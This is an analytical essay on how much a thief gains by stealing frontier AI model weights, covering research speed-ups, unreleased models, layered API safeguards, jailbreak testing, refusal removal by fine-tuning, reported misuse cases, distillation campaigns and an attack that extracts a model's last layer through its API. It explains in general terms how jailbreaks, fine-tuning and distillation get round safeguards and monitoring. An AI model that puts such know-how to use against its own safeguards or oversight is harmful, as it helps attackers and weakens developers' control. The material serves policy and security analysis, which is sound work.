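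METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a different reason for acting early in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A developer can stop customers or staff from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR therefore recommends that developers secure their weights before they build more powerful models.

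The first two articles are not independent of each other. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, includes both in a list of its work that accompanies its *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. METR's argument came from outside IAPS.

### Models that speed up AI research

The argument is strongest for a model that can help build the next one. Banerjee, who doubts most of the other motives for stealing weights, gives the example of a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor.

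That factor is the research multiplier: the speed of research with the model divided by its speed without any AI. If the multipliers stay constant, the extra progress from a theft is:

**extra progress = (multiplier with the stolen model − multiplier with the best substitute) × months until release**

Suppose a developer finishes a model that lets researchers work three times as fast as they would without AI, and keeps it inside the company for six months. A rival starts eight months behind and already works 1.5 times as fast by using public models. In those six months, the rival would make as much progress as it would in 9 months without AI. If it stole the model at the start, it would make 18 months of progress, a gain of 9 months.

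The table also includes a case in which a rival steals the model but has too few chips to get the full benefit. The developer makes 18 months of progress in every case.

| Rival's situation | Its multiplier | Its progress in six months | How far behind it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| Theft, but short of chips | 2 | 12 months | 14 months |
| Theft with full benefit | 3 | 18 months | 8 months |

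Even if the rival gets the full benefit of stealing the developer's best model, its research only stops falling further behind. It doesn't catch up, because the developer has the same model and a head start. To take the lead, the rival would need another advantage, such as more computing power. AI Frontiers suggests that China has one in its superior energy infrastructure and willingness to build at scale. But electricity is useful for AI research only if there are enough chips to use it.

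The gain can also compound. Suppose the rival uses its 18 months of progress to build a successor with a multiplier of 5. Without the theft, it could only have rented the original model after release, with a multiplier of 3. Over the next six months, the rival makes 30 months of progress instead of 18, and its total gain from the theft rises from 9 months to 21.

Several things would keep a real thief below these figures. New training methods have to be tested in experiments, which take chips and time no matter how quickly a model proposes the methods. Someone also has to choose the experiments and judge the results. The weights do not come with the developer's training data. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a model that automates research needs extensive access to a company's code, training systems and computing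 power. A thief would have to supply all of these.

Real multipliers also appear to be lower than 3. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its work but had not doubled the pace of progress, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company was less confident of this than before, because its best internal tests could no longer keep up with its models. If an internal model had a multiplier of 1.8, public models had one of 1.6, and release was three months away, stealing the internal model would give a rival an extra 0.6 months of progress, or about 18 days.

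The argument is therefore mostly about models that may come soon. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning. It worries most about a far more extreme scenario, in which AI research speeds itself up enough to achieve the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's concern that an authoritarian regime with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could turn that lead into a major advantage in science and technology. A head start of a few months could then matter enormously.

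### How many models stay unreleased

*The Hidden AI Frontier* mostly concerned models on their way to release. By 2026 developers were also selling some models only to selected customers and using others they had no plans to sell.

| Model | Access before or instead of public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months inside the company |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | At least three weeks of outside testing |
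| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal from 24 February 2026, then selected partners from 7 April |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 20 government-approved customers from 26 June 2026 |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Invited organisations only |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Internal use, with no plan for release as of August 2026 |

In June, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly announced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both offline. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected broader availability within weeks and did not want such approval to become the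 long-term default. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary process for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

A restricted model is much like an unreleased one to a foreign intelligence service that cannot get onto the customer list. Anthropic recognises that closing off access makes stealing the weights more attractive. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, stricter customer checks and defences against distillation have this effect because they make it harder to get a model's abilities by other routes.

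Some models may never go on sale. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that developers would keep their large base models internal and sell cheaper models distilled from them, partly because selling the originals would let competitors distil them. An outsider who wanted the original would then have to steal it, no matter how long the company had been selling the smaller version.

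### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its *Risk Report* in August 2026. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating training data and agentic work, in which the model carries out tasks over many steps. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to release it.

How much a thief would have gained from Model 2 depends on how one measures its ability. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5. Mowshowitz equates that difference to only about a month of progress. Lü (2026) notes in *国产模型紧追* ("Chinese models in close pursuit") that the margin of error is wide. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the report, Anthropic considered Model 2 better than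 Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall.

Model 2 had a clearer lead on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. It scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent. These results suggest that an internal model can be only slightly better in general but considerably more useful for building AI. They should be read with some caution, because the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, higher than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. The problems also come from Anthropic's own work, so a thief with different systems might benefit less.

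### Unfinished models and stolen access

Model 2 is one of the "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" that Anthropic described to Axios. Another, Model 1, was about as capable as the two Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. A thief who stole an experimental version at random might get a model worse than those already on sale to the public.

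An unfinished model can still be valuable to a thief who can finish training it. Developers also make internal "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards, which may suit a thief who wants to misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to test how much the model could help people with virology. A thief who stole that version would not have to remove the refusals, though that is seldom the hardest part of misusing stolen weights.

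Developers may not know which internal models most need protection, because they have not finished testing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this point about the most advanced unreleased models, whose abilities may be especially hard to assess, which makes it hard to judge how much damage a thief could do with them. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before a company's staff begin using a model widely. Until those tests are complete, a developer that strongly protects only the models it knows to be dangerous could leave another dangerous model poorly protected.

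Outsiders can also sometimes get access to a model before its release. Employees and contractors use internal models through the company's own systems, and someone can steal that access without taking the weights. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AI Frontiers. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks.

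Such access could be a good substitute for the weights if the thief has a short task. It would be much less useful for months of research, because the developer can cut it off. Anthropic closed the April breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Releasing models sooner

A developer could also reduce the gain from theft by releasing its models sooner. If it cut the six-month delay before release in the research example to one month, the rival's gain from stealing the model would fall from 9 months of progress to 1.5. After release, the rival could get the same multiplier through the API if it could get an account and the API allowed the work.

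Companies sometimes move quickly from withholding a model to releasing one of similar capability. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported such a plan in late May, less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public as too dangerous. The company said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards. Even so, more than three months passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the announcement of Fable 5, the model meant for the public.

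Delaney and Acharya see the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get similar help. Releasing the model immediately would remove this protection. The models most worth holding back for safety may therefore also be the ones a hostile state would most like to steal.

Commercial pressure can also work against early release. A company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason not to sell it to competitors, who could use it to catch up. If developers act on this, the period before release could lengthen as research multipliers rise. The gain from theft would then increase both because the stolen model speeds up research more and because it stays unreleased for longer.

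### Whether released models can have less protection

The arguments so far support giving unreleased models more protection than they have now. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, judge that the industry's security is probably insufficient against the most sophisticated attackers. After the arrival of Mythos, *Closing the AI Security Gap* argued that companies have not matched their security to their most advanced internal models. Anthropic's August report supports this assessment, since the company's current weight security standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the bar of stopping such attackers.

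The claim that developers can give released models less protection is much stronger. The articles in AI Frontiers and the Cipher Brief treat internal models as the greater concern, but neither makes this claim. METR's reasoning counts against it, because a thief can still take the weights of a released model.

A difference in value isn't enough to support the stronger claim. A developer that could protect only one model should choose the unreleased one because it is more valuable, but in the invented example earlier, a state could still gain $590 million by stealing the released one. The developer would also have to show that weakening the released model's protection frees people or money that can protect the unreleased one.

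Delaney and colleagues think that an unreleased model, though valuable, is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. A thief who wants to misuse a model and does not care about leading in AI research might therefore do better to steal the released one, provided it is already capable enough for the purpose.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the publicly available Fable 5 and the invitation-only Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, so Anthropic could not relax the protection of one without exposing the other.

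## What stolen weights allow that an API refuses

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights. If a member of the public asks Fable 5 to exploit a software flaw, a filter blocks the request and a weaker model answers instead. An approved security organisation can get that help from Mythos 5, and someone who stole the weights could get it without approval.

How much stolen weights help someone misuse a model depends on how well the API's safeguards work. If a patient customer can get around them, there is little reason to steal the model for that purpose. If the safeguards hold, the weights give a thief abilities that most people cannot get through the API.

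### The layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards so a request that gets past one may fail at the next. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has most of the kinds of safeguards in use.

The innermost layer is the model's tendency to refuse, which the developer instils through training. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow stricter rules, which the company switches on for accounts it considers risky. Astra then refuses most hacking requests that could serve either defence or attack.

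Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. Some of Astra's filters monitor the model's internal calculations while it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until another program has checked it. Other filters check the conversation itself. A fast program flags anything related to biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower one decides whether to block it.

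Account checks determine which customers get which abilities. OpenAI gives vetted defenders fuller access to Astra's hacking skills through its Daybreak Blue programme, and Anthropic runs similar programmes for security and biology.

Developers also monitor use over time, because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help spot such attacks. When a developer finds misuse, it can ban the account.

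| Layer | Where it is | What a thief has to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Remove them with further training, or get around them |
| Filters | In separate software | Leave them out |
| Account checks | In the developer's sign-up process | Nothing |
| Monitoring and logs | On the developer's servers | Nothing |
| Bans | In the developer's control of accounts | Nothing |

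Even if the thief left the trained refusals in place, they would be easier to bypass than behind the API, because the thief could make any number of attempts without anyone noticing.

### How much the safeguards hold back

OpenAI measured how often its models complete hacking tasks under the standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue. In one set of tasks, the model has to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that an attacker could use a particular flaw. In another, it has to test a system's defences by attacking it.

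| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking systems to test them | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The gap between ordinary and vetted customers is therefore very large. A thief's gain could be even larger, because Daybreak Blue keeps some restrictions. In a separate test of more open-ended hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even with vetted access. The tests behind these figures measured whether the safeguards hinder defenders, not how well they resist someone determined to get around them.

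Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient to release Astra to the public, but that judgement does not cover a stolen copy.

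Anthropic restricts biology more broadly than hacking. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since used Opus 5 for the blocked biology requests. One result that concerned Anthropic came from a test on the shells of simple viruses used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

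### How well the safeguards resist attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its developer meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one.

At the end of 2025, jailbreaking a model through its API was still a good substitute for stealing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined during two years of testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

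But some developers were making their safeguards harder to bypass. The institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting the second to help took more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

Even seven hours of the expert's time would cost only $1,400 at an assumed $200 an hour, while an operation by a criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3 class can cost up to $1 million. A syndicate with the right expert would have had little reason to steal that model just to get a few forbidden answers.

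Protection also varied widely between developers and subjects. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent models, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it. If a model's API safeguards are weak, stealing its weights may therefore add little to misuse, even if the model is very capable.

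The best-protected models of 2026 appear to be harder to break. Before Fable 5's launch in June, outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks and found no universal one. Another outside tester sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. In February the institute had announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

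The 1,000 hours cannot be compared directly with the earlier seven, because the seven-hour attack succeeded and the 1,000-hour search did not. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports more than 700,000 hours of automated searching for jailbreaks, measured in Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly a year of computing on 80 such chips. OpenAI estimates that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. Some of the blocked activity is harmless, since OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. Neither number measures how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

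### When a jailbreak gains little

Some jailbreaks don't give an attacker everything the weights would. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to the US restrictions that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed none of the model's special hacking abilities. When the company tested weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every one it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

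Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Stolen weights lack this safety margin, and a thief who removes the refusals can use all of the model's knowledge.

The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Theft would rate very high on the second criterion, but could rate low on the first if the model is no better than what people can already use freely.

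### Long tasks

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks for single tasks because serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. The company argues that if each exchange requires its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker needs exponentially more resources.

Suppose an attack takes 100 exchanges and each has a 95 percent chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance of completing all 100 without a block is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 percent. But an attacker who can retry after a block would need only about 105 attempts on average. The safeguards therefore work much better if a block has consequences, such as a closer look at the account or a ban, and someone running stolen weights faces none.

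A universal jailbreak weakens this protection because it can keep working across exchanges. An attacker could also get around the filters by stealing a vetted customer's login, which is among the threats OpenAI prepares for. The login would give the attacker much of what the table above shows for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI could still monitor the account and close it.

### Fine-tuning through an API

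*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers weakened a model's refusals through a fine-tuning API. In one from 2023, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's service with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

That result shows that trained refusals can be shallow, but it comes from an old model. A developer can inspect a customer's training examples, test the fine-tuned model and keep its usual filters running. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute warned in 2025 that fine-tuning services may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. A developer that sells fine-tuning with few checks gives a potential thief an easy alternative to stealing the weights.

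### What monitoring caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. The threat report covers only the most notable cases, so it doesn't give a rate of misuse.

The cases show how much help people could already get through an API. A Russian-speaking operator, whom public reports link to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator used AI to check whether security products had detected the group's malware. If they had, AI agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

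In another case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole other companies' API keys, which give software access to an account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Checking who opens an account does little to prevent misuse by someone who later takes it over.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers the report's cases outside hacking. A group in Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket, though the test appears to have failed. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on other models on local machines and kept working. A ban cuts off further help from a model but doesn't disable software the model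 has already written.

As with the hacker in Addis Ababa, stolen weights would mainly have kept these people from being interrupted and exposed. An intelligence service would value that more than a gang would, because Anthropic shared what it learned with the authorities and other companies.

Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable 5 or its Mythos models. This may mean their stronger safeguards work, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period. Attackers may also have chosen older models because these were good enough and easier to misuse.

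The report includes only the cases Anthropic detected. If monitoring catches nine cases in ten, 20 known cases imply about two undetected ones, but if it catches one in ten, they imply 180. Nobody outside the company can tell which rate is closer to the truth, and Anthropic may not know either. The undetected cases are also likely to involve the most careful users, including the states most capable of stealing weights.

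### Open-weight models as a stand-in

Open-weight models are the best evidence of what happens when a developer no longer controls the safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and that its experts could break open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones.

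Removing refusals only gives access to what a model can already do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it investigated how much further an attacker could go. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on practice challenges in breaking into computer systems.

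The result still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not greatly advance what such models could do.

This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but much less so about stolen weights. OpenAI was deciding whether gpt-oss was safe to publish, and would have had reason to withhold it if the results had been worse. Astra was already at the "Critical" level for hacking before any attacker had trained it further, so a thief would start with a far more dangerous model.

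Some researchers have tried to make models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make doing so too burdensome. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in 2025 by training models with 6.9 billion weights without documents about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The models still resisted learning the missing material after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Other attempts have worked less well, and OpenAI researchers found that the filtering they tried was ineffective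 for gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A thief who steals a frontier model is unlikely to face this defence in full. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access to Fable 5 without its biology filters, which would be pointless if the model lacked the knowledge. The filters therefore block access to knowledge in the weights.

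Fine-tuning can take more memory than running a model, so a thief might need more than the 25 chips in the earlier example, and careless training can make a model less capable. But the thief would have to fine-tune the model only once, and could then copy the altered version.

### Attacks on encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

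Signs of this ability had appeared earlier. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Those attacks did not affect any system in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the December findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A customer who asks for such help may therefore be refused, while a thief with the same model's weights could keep asking. An intelligence service with the weights could also ask without revealing which systems it hoped to break.

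It is uncertain how much a thief could achieve this way, because the companies did not say whether any released model could find the same weaknesses, or how much their own experts contributed. A thief would have to repeat the discovery without the companies' methods. Stealing the written findings could be easier than stealing a model and searching for the weaknesses again. That may be why the companies restricted the findings as well as tightening security around their most capable models.

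Any advantage should also shrink as organisations adopt the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems over by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

### Where the difference is large

For misuse, the value of stolen weights depends more on whether the API blocks the help an attacker needs than on how serious the crime is. It also depends on how long the attacker needs that help and whether they can risk being noticed.

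| Kind of misuse | What an API account offers | What stolen weights would add | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, phishing and routine break-ins | Most of the help needed, until a ban | Freedom from bans | Small |
| Software for surveillance or conventional weapons | Much of the engineering work | Secrecy and uninterrupted use | Small for most users, larger for states |
| New exploits for well-protected systems | Little from the best-defended models without a strong jailbreak or a vetted account | The model's full hacking ability | Large |
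| Advanced work on dangerous viruses | Little from the best-defended models | Unrestricted advice at every stage | Large if weaker models cannot do the same |
| Attacks on widely used cryptography | Less as safeguards improve | A chance to search in private | Uncertain, possibly large |

Stolen weights allow much more than an API only when the model's safeguards work well. If someone published a reliable universal jailbreak for Astra, many people could use the blocked abilities until OpenAI fixed the problem, and having the weights would add less during that time. An open-weight model of similar ability would narrow the difference permanently.

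In biology, the main advantage of having the weights may be the ability to keep asking questions. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated advice tailored to each problem in the laboratory. Through an API, one successful jailbreak might supply a set of instructions, but months of follow-up questions would give the developer many chances to notice and close the account. A group with its own copy of the model could ask for help after every failed experiment without that risk.

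## How much of a model can be copied through its API

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. An API customer can use it to make a copy that, unlike API access, the original developer cannot log, filter or withdraw. The closer the copy comes to the original, the less reason a rival has to steal the released model's weights.

### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on those answers is the student. For the student, a company normally starts with a model that it has already trained on trillions of tokens, or with an open-weight model, and uses the teacher to improve it.

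The company first chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

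The company then collects the answers. It also wants the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes datasets in which each example contains the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

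The student then trains by predicting the teacher's response to each prompt, one token at a time, while software adjusts the student's weights to make that response more likely.

The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria for this purpose. An advantage over imitation is that a model can sometimes recognise a better answer than it would have written, so a student trained this way could overtake its teacher on some tasks.

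### What text leaves out

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the classic form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, as well as from the correct one. For a language model, the possible answers at each step are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and a standard measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

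**loss = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )**

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The table shows an invented example in which both models complete "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
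|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.106 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.032 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.227 |

Someone with the teacher's weights can read all of its probabilities from a single run of the model. An API that returns only text gives one token from that run, most likely "Canberra". The student can still learn from it, using the simpler loss −ln q(Canberra), which is 0.51 here. But the answer doesn't show that the teacher gave Sydney four times the probability of Melbourne. To discover that, the customer would have to ask repeatedly, and "Melbourne" would appear only about 20 times in 1,000 answers.

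With enough samples, training a student model on text pushes it towards the same result as training it on the original model's output probabilities. Returning only text therefore slows copying but doesn't set a firm limit on it. Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle, because no number of final answers will show the steps that led to them.

### Extracting weights exactly

Under some conditions an API can reveal actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20.

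The attack relied on the last step of a language model's calculation, which multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width. Babbage had a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so every set of 50,000 scores was a combination of the same 2,048 patterns. The researchers collected more than 2,048 complete sets of scores and counted how many were independent of one another, which gave them the width. The same data gave them the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

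The API reported the probabilities of only the few likeliest tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised one token after another into the reported group, then subtracted the boost to recover its original score. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000.

The attack recovered only the last layer. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000, that layer would hold 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The earlier layers do nearly all the computation, and they include steps that the researchers' algebra cannot undo. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers.

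OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack also needs token scores, which an API that returns only text does not supply. The large campaigns that developers have reported since then have targeted the teacher model's answers and reasoning, which can improve a student model without revealing any of the teacher's weights.

### How close students come

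Early models trained on another model's answers copied its style better than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the resulting models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the training brought little or no improvement on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

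Reasoning traces made distillation much more effective. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. R1 has 671 billion weights, while the smaller models in the table have between 1.5 and 32 billion. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
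|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 55.5 | 28.9 |
| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 37.6 | 16.9 |

A student about a twentieth of the teacher's size scored within ten points of it on all four tests. The smaller students did well only on the easier mathematics. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the model solved only 47 percent of the competition problems.

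These students had better training data than an outsider would get, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could record all of its reasoning. The tests also consist of short problems with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a student can carry out a software project lasting days, or knows an obscure virology fact absent from its training examples.

Copying can take very little computing. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model of 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition mathematics rose from 26.7 percent to 56.7 percent, partly because they also made it reason for longer before answering. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $25 at the rental price used earlier. The cost was so low because Alibaba had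 already paid to train the underlying model, and the 1,000 examples mostly taught it to use what it had already learned.

Evidence on the distilled models of 2026 comes largely from the companies whose models were copied. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than Chinese companies have collected, but it does not give scores. Testing a model through its maker's own service can also be misleading. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and shown customers Claude's replies as Kimi's, so anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been testing Claude. Testers can avoid this problem if the model's weights are downloadable, because they can run it themselves.

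### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report added four more companies, with a count or evidence for each, and gave much larger numbers for some of the first three. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each company.

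| Company | Period | Exchanges | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | Agentic coding and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | Reasoning and grading |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replaying its own users' coding sessions |
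| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Reasoning and hacking |
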